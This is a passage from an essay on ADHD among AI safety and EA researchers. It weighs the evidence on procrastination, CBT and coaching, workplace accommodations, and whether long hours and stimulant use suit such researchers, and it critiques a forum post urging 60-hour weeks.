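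Borretti distinguishes three kinds of procrastination. In the first, a person wants to do the task but gets distracted, and medication and a few tricks deal with this. In the second, the task makes them anxious. In the third, they can't make a decision the task depends on, and Borretti has no general solution beyond talking to people and writing the arguments down. Research involves many such decisions, so a researcher could respond well to medication and still get stuck on them.

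Borretti's order makes sense for people who can get a stimulant and tolerate it, but it comes from one person's experience. Some people try several drugs without finding one that suits them. They have to start with the methods, and they probably need other people to provide more of the structure, since a to-do list doesn't help someone who forgets to open it.

### A six-month paper

Suppose a researcher agrees in January to write a paper on whether a new monitoring method catches deceptive answers from a language model. The paper is due at the end of June, and nobody expects to see anything before then.

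A researcher has "work on paper" on her to-do list. The task is too vague to start, so in January she reads loosely related articles. In February she waits for a free day to run the first experiment but never gets one. In March the first results are disappointing, and she stops opening the project folder. She spends most of April on an interesting side question about the dataset. By May she has forgotten why she excluded a third of the examples and has to work it out again before she can write anything.

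| What goes wrong | What she could do | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| She can't picture the next step | Write "list five papers that test similar methods" | She can begin without making another decision |
| She waits for a free day | Open the project for 30 minutes every working day | She remembers where she was, so short sessions become useful |
| She avoids a bad result | Open the folder with a colleague beside her | She doesn't face it alone, and the colleague may see a way forward |
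| She follows a side question | Write it down and set a timer before exploring it | The timer interrupts her if she doesn't notice the drift herself |
| She forgets her reasons | End each session with two lines on what she did and why | She no longer has to keep them in her head |
| Nobody is waiting | Promise a section to a named reader every month | Being late now has a cost in February, not only in June |

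The daily half-hour comes from Borretti, who says it can be spent just looking at the project and thinking about it. Over 26 weeks it adds up to 65 hours, or about eight working days, even if she always stops when the timer rings.

If she could have only one of these, the monthly reader would be the best choice, because the reader will ask where the section is, while she has to remember to use all the other methods. Her supervisor should ask to see the text, because a monthly meeting at which she says the paper is going fine changes nothing.

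### What therapy adds

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for ADHD teaches many of the same methods. A therapist helps patients practise planning and organising, and works on beliefs such as "I always fail at this" that lead them to avoid things. López-Pinar, Selaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive behavioral therapy effects on global functioning*, examined whether CBT improves adults' daily lives as well as their symptoms. EMJ's *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adult ADHD* reports evidence from 70 studies with 5,152 participants. The numbers below are standardised mean differences, the same unit as for the drug trials.

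| Outcome | After treatment | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Functioning at work | Largest improvement | Still strong |
| Functioning overall | 0.47 better | 0.67 better |
| Social life | Small to moderate improvement | Lasted |
| Academic functioning | Moderate improvement | Did not last |
| Quality of life | 0.28 better | Often did not last |

An effect of 0.47 means that the average person who had CBT functioned better than about 68% of the comparison group. The strong result for work is encouraging, because the drug trials rarely measured work. But writing a paper over six months is a lot like studying, and the gains in studying faded. ADHD Evidence Project's *Meta-analysis* (2026) reports that CBT did not always beat other active treatments, so part of the benefit may come from regular attention and support. A weekly appointment with someone who asks what you did is itself a form of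 external structure.

Individual therapy worked better than group therapy, and longer courses were associated with larger gains. In *Does Attention‐Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Predominant Presentation Matter?*, a randomised trial of 80 adults, twelve sessions likewise led to greater long-term gains in functioning than six, although observers saw more improvement in symptoms after six. CBT also seems to add to the benefits of medication. *Efficacy of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Combined with Pharmacotherapy Versus Pharmacotherapy Alone* (2023) pooled six randomised trials and found that the combination reduced symptoms more than medication alone.

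The longest follow-up, *Long-term effects of cognitive behavioural therapy on the quality of life* (Wettstein, Navarro-Ovando and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It contacted Dutch patients four to eight years after treatment. All had received medication and at least one session of education about ADHD, and about half had also chosen CBT. Quality of life in the CBT group rose from 42.4 to 67.7 during treatment, then fell to 51.5. In the other group it rose from 46.4 to 70.8, then fell to 52.6. The groups didn't differ significantly, even on the part of the scale that covers productivity. Only 159 of 627 patients replied, and people who choose therapy may differ from those who don't, so this is weak evidence that CBT has no lasting effect. It is better evidence that patients' quality of life declines once treatment ends, with or without CBT.

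### Eight extra hours a week?

Rethink Wellbeing runs the CBT Lab, an eight-week online course for people in EA in which trained volunteers lead groups of five or six. In advertising the 2026 course, Rethink Wellbeing cites gains equivalent to about eight extra working hours a week, six of which it counts as "impactful". If that were right, the course would be worth more than almost anything else a researcher could do with the time.

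Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* explains how the charity reached the same figure in 2024. Participants worked 2.7 more hours a week than before. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which the charity converted into another 5.2 hours. Two-thirds of the extra hours therefore come from participants' ratings of their own productivity.

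The 2.7 hours are uncertain too, because there was no control group. People tend to join a course like this when things are going badly, and some would have recovered anyway. Of the 59 who started, the charity could count only the 48 who finished and filled in the later survey. *How to increase EAs productive hours by up to 35%* reports that the average working week in the 2023 group rose from 23 hours to 28. Starting at 23 hours suggests that many participants were students or part-time workers, whose hours can change for many reasons. The course is also not designed for ADHD, and it takes about five hours a week while it lasts. It may well help, and people can pay what they like, but the evidence is too weak to plan around gaining a day a week.

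### Coaching for procrastination

The non-profit Overcome ran a randomised trial of coaching for procrastination and recruited about a third of the participants through the EA Forum. Each client had four weekly video sessions with one of five trained volunteers. The volunteers used CBT techniques to help clients identify what triggered their procrastination, make a plan and revise it. Among the 114 people analysed, those who had coaching reported far less procrastination after four weeks than those on a waiting list, an effect of 1.52 standard deviations.

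That is more than twice the effect of stimulants, but the two numbers aren't comparable. The comparison group in the drug trials took a placebo without knowing it, while people on Overcome's waiting list knew they had received nothing. Overcome also ran the trial of its own coaching, and the participants rated themselves. It followed the coached group for another month but not the waiting list, so the trial can't show how long the advantage lasts. One participant wrote that their procrastination was still well down, "although the relapse is real".

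The trial also selected people for procrastination, not ADHD. According to Overcome's registration, *Overcoming Procrastination in Adults*, the trial excluded anyone with moderate to severe anxiety or depression, which would rule out many adults with ADHD. Still, a researcher who qualifies has little to lose by trying the coaching, since it is short and the Infrastructure Fund has paid for 200 free places for people in EA.

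### A community that didn't go ahead

A group of people with similar difficulties could also provide regular company. In 2023 Victor Wang considered setting up an online community for neurodivergent people in EA, and sent a survey to almost 80 people who had listed an interest in neurodivergence at a virtual EA conference. More than 40% filled it in, and a surprising number offered to help. The survey doesn't show how common ADHD is in EA, because Wang sent it only to people who had already shown an interest in neurodivergence.

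Wang shelved the plan anyway. Judging from other online groups, Wang expected a few hundred members within a few years, with fewer than ten coming to a monthly event. Wang thought even the most successful group in EA's history might draw fewer than thirty. Raising attendance would have taken constant promotion, and Wang felt that chasing turnout would defeat the purpose of a place where people could fit in. These numbers were guesses, but a group of ten is enough for someone who needs two people to work beside each week.

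### AI assistants

AI assistants can take over some of the steps where people get stuck. They can turn "work on paper" into a list of small tasks, keep a record of what the researcher decided last week, or write a rough paragraph for her to correct, which is usually easier than starting from an empty page. Borretti sometimes tells Claude the plan for the day and reports back as things get done, all in one conversation, so Claude already has the context when something goes wrong.

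They also give researchers new chances to get distracted. If an assistant takes ten minutes to run an analysis, the researcher must remember to come back to it, and if she starts something else meanwhile, she has two tasks to keep in mind. Sasi's account of distraction suggests that this wait is risky because she has no next step. But some people like frequent switching. Sasi finds long stretches of writing easier when he can turn every few minutes to a role-playing game with a friend. A researcher who loses an hour after starting a run could set an alert for when it finishes and write down beforehand what she will check.

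An AI assistant is a poor substitute for a colleague who expects the work on Thursday, because a researcher can close the conversation without letting anyone down. Steven Safren, whose CBT manual the Dutch clinicians followed, says in Psychology Tools' *Meet The Expert* that technology often works best with a "human touch", particularly for accountability, though this is his expert opinion rather than a trial result.

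### What employers have to do

An accommodation is a change to a job, workplace or hiring process that allows a disabled person to apply for or do the job. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers with at least 15 employees to provide reasonable accommodations unless doing so would cause undue hardship. Many AI safety organisations are smaller than that, but state law may still cover them (California's applies to employers with at least five employees). In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires employers of any size to make "reasonable adjustments".

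Both laws cover ADHD only if it substantially limits the person, and in Britain the effect must also have lasted, or be likely to last, at least a year. Both generally disregard the benefit of medication, so someone who copes well on a stimulant can still qualify. Fellows and grant holders have weaker protection, since many are not legally employees. Other parts of the same laws may protect them, but they should ask a programme what it offers before accepting a place.

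The most useful accommodations in research cost little. Written instructions after a meeting help people who would otherwise miss or forget much of what was said. Interim deadlines help if a manager reads the work submitted. A quiet room or permission to work from home reduces interruptions, but some people with ADHD concentrate better around others, so employers should ask before moving anyone.

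Organisations in EA and AI safety often ask applicants for a timed piece of work. A candidate with ADHD who spends twenty minutes getting started on a two-hour test has lost a sixth of her time, and an extra 25% would give her thirty more minutes. Other candidates might object that more time would help them too, which is a good reason to give everyone a generous limit unless the job requires speed. Removing the limit altogether could make things worse, since a candidate with ADHD may spend a whole weekend on a test meant to take an afternoon. She might do best with a fixed start time, a written brief and a limit that leaves some slack.

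### Whether to tell an employer

To get extra time on a test, a candidate usually has to ask before the employer has decided whether to hire her. Discrimination is illegal, but a candidate rarely learns why she was rejected. The field is also small, and hiring managers talk to one another. American employers must keep medical information confidential, which offers some protection but doesn't change the impression her request made on the people who saw it.

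She can avoid part of the risk by asking for the change without giving the reason. "Could you send me the brief in writing?" is an ordinary request, and so is asking a manager for a deadline in March. But an employer who doesn't know about a disability, and couldn't reasonably be expected to know, generally has no legal duty to accommodate it. If the manager refuses, or she needs something less ordinary, she will probably have to disclose her ADHD. It is usually safer to wait until she has a written offer before disclosing, unless she needs accommodations for the hiring process itself.

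## Does a high-intensity work culture suit people with ADHD?

In a high-intensity work culture, people admire long hours, urgency, constant availability and personal sacrifice for the work. Adjusting one person's job to accommodate her ADHD doesn't change what her colleagues admire. Some people with ADHD hope to do well in such a culture because they concentrate best under pressure.

Whether an intense job suits someone with ADHD depends partly on what makes it intense. It could be long hours, urgency, novelty, autonomy, high moral stakes or job insecurity, and a job can have some of these without the others. A conference organiser has urgent deadlines but little choice about what to do next, while a researcher on a grant has a lot of choice and may have no deadline for months. Someone at a well-run institute might work 40 hours a week on a problem she thinks could decide whether humanity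 survives.

The argument that people with ADHD suit intense work in EA and AI safety has three premises:

1. People with ADHD concentrate well when something is urgent or interesting.
2. Jobs in these fields are both urgent and interesting.
3. The extra concentration is worth more than the cost in sleep, mistakes and burnout.

### Is ADHD an advantage in research?

Many people with ADHD report that urgency and interest help. Bye's interviewees finished things when a deadline was close, and Emma Baker, who has ADHD and wrote the essay *attention (!) deficit (!) hyperactivity (!) disorder (!)*, finds that distant goals barely register. But people aren't always interested in the task they need to do. At school, Baker had a maths test and a French project on a regional food. Baker researched the rules for Comté cheese in great detail, may never have opened the maths book, and later needed the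 algebra. People call this kind of absorption hyperfocus, and Baker has also hyperfocused on doodling through an exam review.

Some people think the wandering is useful. The LessWrong post *ADHD is about the Voluntary vs Involuntary actions* argues that ADHD limits how much a person can do by deliberate choice, which pushes them to explore instead of following conventional paths. One commenter with ADHD has several papers at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and has slowly come to think that it is "objectively working". The commenter wonders whether the papers came from drifting towards "beautiful research directions" while trying to do something else, or whether ADHD is holding back a talent that would bring far more success with some self-control. The commenter says that fear of the second possibility feeds an unhealthy level of ambition.

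The commenter can't tell from the papers whether ADHD helped, because they can't see the career they would have had with better treatment or without ADHD. People with ADHD who drifted and published nothing are also less likely to write about it as a secret superpower. A psychiatry resident with ADHD replied that it had been "nothing but negative", and cited a genetic study which found that natural selection had acted against ADHD-associated variants since the Palaeolithic. That finding is a reason to doubt that ADHD evolved because it was useful, but it is weak evidence about whether ADHD helps people do computer vision research.

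Another commenter, who doesn't have ADHD, described a partner with ADHD who may notice a weed on the way in from the car and spend hours gardening before she reaches the house. The commenter thinks she is better at seizing opportunities as they turn up, but worse at exploring complex, abstract subjects, because that requires returning to the same subject repeatedly. Research seems to need the second ability more, since a surprising direction is worth little until somebody has worked on it for months.

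Academics with these traits are often more positive. *Imagine what we could achieve if we were supported to thrive*, a study of neurodivergent university staff, particularly those with ADHD, found that creativity and hyperfocus can be strengths, but also found trouble managing time and energy. In *Strengths, Challenges, and Experiences of Neurodivergent Faculty in Academia*, Bressman, Fritz and colleagues surveyed 66 faculty members who identified as neurodivergent. Of these, 78.5% thought their condition gave them strengths and 92.2% thought it gave them weaknesses, but they generally felt the strengths outweighed the weaknesses. However, all of them already had academic jobs, so they aren't a fair sample of everyone who tried to get one.

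### High stakes are not a deadline

Work on AI risk is interesting at first. Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed the psychology researcher Spencer Greenberg for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, remembers a "high" on first coming to believe that existential risks, such as human extinction, were real and neglected. But by the fourth month of a project, a researcher may be rerunning the same experiment with slightly different settings, which is dull even though the subject is still important.

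The work is also less urgent day to day than it sounds. A researcher who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe within three years has a strong reason to work on safety, but that belief doesn't give her a deadline for her methods section. According to the LessWrong post, an action is less likely to happen at all when the timeline is longer and the reward more distant. High stakes could even make starting harder, if the paper feels too important to write badly.

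The stakes produce a constant supply of news, and each new model or alarming forecast is more novel than the paper a researcher is supposed to be writing. Greenberg estimates that at least 97% of the time, checking stressful news only reminds people of a danger they already knew about. He reads one general news story a day and suggests that people in AI choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest.

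Some jobs in these fields have real, near deadlines. An operations manager has to book the venue before the conference, and a policy analyst may have until Friday to answer a government consultation. The argument that a high-intensity culture suits people with ADHD is much stronger for these jobs than for one where someone has a year to write a paper.

### How strained people in the field are

Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other high-impact causes. The respondents chose from a list of psychological challenges, and the median person chose six. The most common were

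- difficulty switching off from work (68%),
- impostor syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's job (60%),
- burnout (59%),
- guilt (56%), and
- anxiety or worry (54%).

The challenges had made 52% at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

These percentages are uncertain. Clearer Thinking recruited through an open call on the EA Forum that named the topic, so people who were struggling had more reason to respond. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in the field. With 80 answers, even a random sample could easily be off by 11 percentage points in either direction. The call also invited people who had left such work, but someone who burned out and stopped reading the forum would probably have missed it.

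Greenberg gave no separate figures for people with ADHD when he presented the survey's main results. The survey is decent evidence that strain is common in these fields, but it offers none on whether people with ADHD are more strained than their colleagues.

### Existential risk or insecure careers?

A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety argues in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* that their problems come from working in an unusual field. Zsolt Kelly Bene, commenting on the EA Forum, thinks this is partly true "but it's also flattering". In Bene's view, AI safety may simply have the same long hours, perfectionism and competition for status as other high-pressure research jobs. Bene asked GPT for comparable figures from academia, and they look similar to Greenberg's.

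| High-impact causes | Academia, in Bene's comparison | Why they aren't equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns | Someone can worry about balance and still switch off |
| 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant anxiety symptoms | Ordinary worry counts only in the first |
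| 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant depressive symptoms | One is an item on a list, the other a score on a symptom scale |
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health | Only the first includes cutting back |

Most of the academic figures are real. The 17% and 24% match the pooled estimates in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021). Bene also reports that 49% of PhD students described a long-hours culture at their university, and the proportion was again nearly half in a later survey by the journal Nature. The 51% comes from a survey of postdocs during the pandemic, when many had extra reasons to think about leaving.

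But the questions are too different to show which field is worse. Where both fields have something like a clinical measure, academia looks worse. Roughly a quarter of PhD students had significant depressive symptoms, while Greenberg found very few people with a disorder. This comparison is also crude, but it is evidence against the idea that working on existential risk is uniquely damaging.

Another commenter objected that AI safety has more money than academia and lacks its job insecurity. Bene replied that this is true only for people with stable jobs. A 2025 estimate put the staff of self-described AI safety organisations at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, while training programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another. MATS followed up with 18 alumni five months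 after their extensions ended and found that a third were doing independent research and about 17% were unemployed.

Bene's argument is the stronger one, at least for newcomers. Job insecurity matters for people with ADHD because it adds forms, budgets and references to their research work, and many of them find such tasks hard. Employers can't make the prospect of extinction less frightening, but funders can make posts more secure by funding them for two years instead of six months.

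### How much strain comes with ADHD in any job

A person with ADHD would feel some of the strain in an ordinary job too. *Neurodivergence and well-being*, the Dutch household study, asked people how much stress they had felt at work in the past month, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those with an ADHD diagnosis scored 0.29 points (about 0.3 standard deviations) higher than people of the same age, sex and education without one. People diagnosed with ADD, an older name for ADHD without hyperactivity, did not score clearly higher.

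The gap in general distress was larger. On a six-point scale of anxious and depressed feelings, people with ADHD scored 0.48 higher (about 0.56 standard deviations). This suggests that much of their strain isn't specific to work. However, only around 70 people in the sample had an ADHD diagnosis, and the study doesn't compare types of job, so it can't show whether the gap would be wider at an AI safety organisation than at other workplaces.

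Bressman and colleagues found far more burnout among their neurodivergent faculty, with 73.3% meeting the threshold for high exhaustion and 93.3% for high cynicism. But the respondents were all neurodivergent volunteers, and not all of them had ADHD, so these figures mix the effects of academia, neurodivergence and self-selection. Differences within the group are more informative. People who had to hide their condition reported more burnout, and people with more support from colleagues and their institution reported less. Exhausted people may also see their colleagues as less supportive, so support may not explain the whole difference.

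Working long hours is one way to hide difficulties, but hiding them takes effort. *Experiences of neurodivergent students in graduate STEM programs* describes students who burned out from a combination of overwork and masking (suppressing their traits to seem like everyone else). In *Working with my brain and not against it*, Tamir (2023), a cancer researcher, describes learning during her postdoc that she had ADHD. She had tried for years to make use of traits she couldn't yet name, and went through repeated cycles of overwork and burnout that ended in chronic depression.

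Her account is only one person's, but it best illustrates how the argument that this culture suits people with ADHD can go wrong. The intense periods got her through her training, so from outside the culture would have seemed to suit her. Greenberg and Rodriguez discuss the same boom-and-bust pattern among people working on existential risk. One survey respondent had swung between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". A late night before a deadline may produce a good draft, but poor sleep also makes it harder to plan and start work the next day, and someone with ADHD already has more trouble with both.

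Burnout has causes besides long hours. A report on neurodivergent people at work lists mental load, inconsistent support and inflexible structures as the main ones (NiB and University of Birkbeck, 2026). A 40-hour job with unclear instructions could be harder on someone with ADHD than a 50-hour job with a good manager.

### Sixty hours a week

The EA Forum post *Consider working more hours and taking more stimulants* makes the opposite case. It starts from the idea that people in EA already feel obliged to give away money, and that their work can do good in the same way. Hard work also shows commitment. The post asks people who work 30 to 40 hours a week to try 60 as an experiment, and offers three reasons not to let fear of burnout stop them:

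- Top performers, such as chief executives, often work long hours, so the most productive week may be longer than people think.
- Working more means learning faster, which pays off over a whole career, especially for people near the start of one.
- If someone at the 99th percentile does 100 times as much good as someone at the 90th, a small chance of getting there could be worth a real risk of burnout.

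It then suggests trying modafinil or amphetamines, citing a survey in which 12.5% of people who had tried Adderall reported a "life-changing effect".

The post concedes that the case for long hours is weaker in research. It quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who can do at most about five hours of difficult writing or programming a day, and the philosopher Will MacAskill, who doubts that a ten-hour day is any better than an eight-hour one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks working harder can often raise output by at most about 25%. The post therefore recommends the experiment mainly for operations, entrepreneurship and community-building.

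A rough calculation shows how much this concession matters. Suppose longer hours raise someone's output by 25% for three years, but she might lose one of those years to burnout. She still produces more overall unless the longer hours raise her risk of burnout by more than 60 percentage points. If they raise her output by only 5%, because she is a researcher who has already used up her most productive hours, that threshold drops to about 14 percentage points. The calculation leaves out how miserable the lost year would be.

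Several commenters objected to the evidence. Stories about top performers leave out everyone who tried the same routine and collapsed. The stimulant figure came from people who chose to take the drugs and knew what they were taking, and the post left out the side effects reported in the same survey. In that survey, lifting weights had a 12% chance of a life-changing effect, almost the same as Adderall.

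The most persuasive reply came from David Althaus, who had once followed the same reasoning. He took moderate doses of amphetamine at most twice a week. This worked for a few months, but then low mood, tiredness and insomnia came on so gradually that he needed several more months to identify the cause. Pushing himself to work more "backfired extremely hard" and he burned out. Althaus thinks a researcher's best ideas may be a hundred times as important as the average one, and that they often come from reading out of curiosity, which doesn't look like work. He had most of the core ideas for one article after cutting his hours. The post uses the value of rare successes to justify working more, but for researchers, Althaus is probably right that it justifies leaving time to think.

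Other commenters warned about tunnel vision on stimulants. One had a friend who took a stimulant every day at a startup and realised only many months later that the company was going nowhere. Another regularly spent three to six hours on tangents while taking them. But one person with a less creative job was happy working 50 to 68 hours a week and still exercised four times a week, and another thought the forum should be able to discuss uncomfortable advice. A third commenter replied that recommending stimulants is riskier than recommending longer hours, and that readers would find the dangers harder to judge.

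One commenter wrote that the advice suits only people who are emotionally stable, have found a normal week easy for years and care about impact above almost everything else. Another added an exception for people with ADHD symptoms, who might have good reason to get a prescription. That is fair, but it supports only the half of the post's title about medication, not the half about working more. A person with ADHD might take medication to finish work by six o'clock, and would lose much of that benefit by using it to stay until ten.

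### Who gets admired

Greenberg thinks people in these communities can come to believe that being the hardest worker earns respect, and then compete over who can "grind themselves the hardest". Rodriguez admitted wanting to be admired for working hard, as well as wanting to do good. Greenberg compares working this way to running a whole race at full speed, which is likely to cause injury. Olympic athletes plan their rest to help them win.

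Admiring people for being hardcore can discourage those with ADHD from asking for help. A researcher who can't start until four in the afternoon may work until midnight to make up for it. If her colleagues see this as dedication, she has less reason to ask for a morning check-in that might get her started at ten. Her manager can avoid encouraging the late nights by praising her finished work and ignoring when she did it.

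A culture of hard work has some benefits. Colleagues who care a great deal about a problem are good to work with, and many people find meaning in high-stakes work. A workplace can offer both without praising people for skipping holidays.

### Two jobs compared

A researcher with ADHD might choose between a 12-week fellowship with weekly supervision and a year working alone on a grant. Both are intense, but in different ways.

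| | Fellowship | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Probably long, but only for three months | Up to her, and nobody notices if she works all night or not at all |
| Urgency | Her supervisor expects something every week | Her final report may be a year away |
| Novelty | New people and a new question | Likely to fade with most of the year still to go |
| Autonomy | Her supervisor helps her choose the next step | She has to choose it herself every morning |
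| Moral stakes | High, but a supervisor can tell her she has done enough | Just as high, with nobody to tell her that |
| Security | She has to apply for her next post during the project | She has several months before she needs to apply |

The grant gives her more security and lets her work at whatever time of day suits her. The fellowship is probably better for getting a paper written, because it breaks a distant goal into tasks due within days. If she tends to overwork, she should ask what hours the other fellows work.

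According to Bene, 63% of past MATS scholars applied for funding to continue as independent researchers straight after the programme. A funder who sees a strong 12-week project may conclude that the applicant will do well alone, even if the project depended on weekly supervision. An applicant who suspects she needs that supervision could ask for the grant to cover an hour a week of a mentor's time, which would cost little compared with a year's salary.
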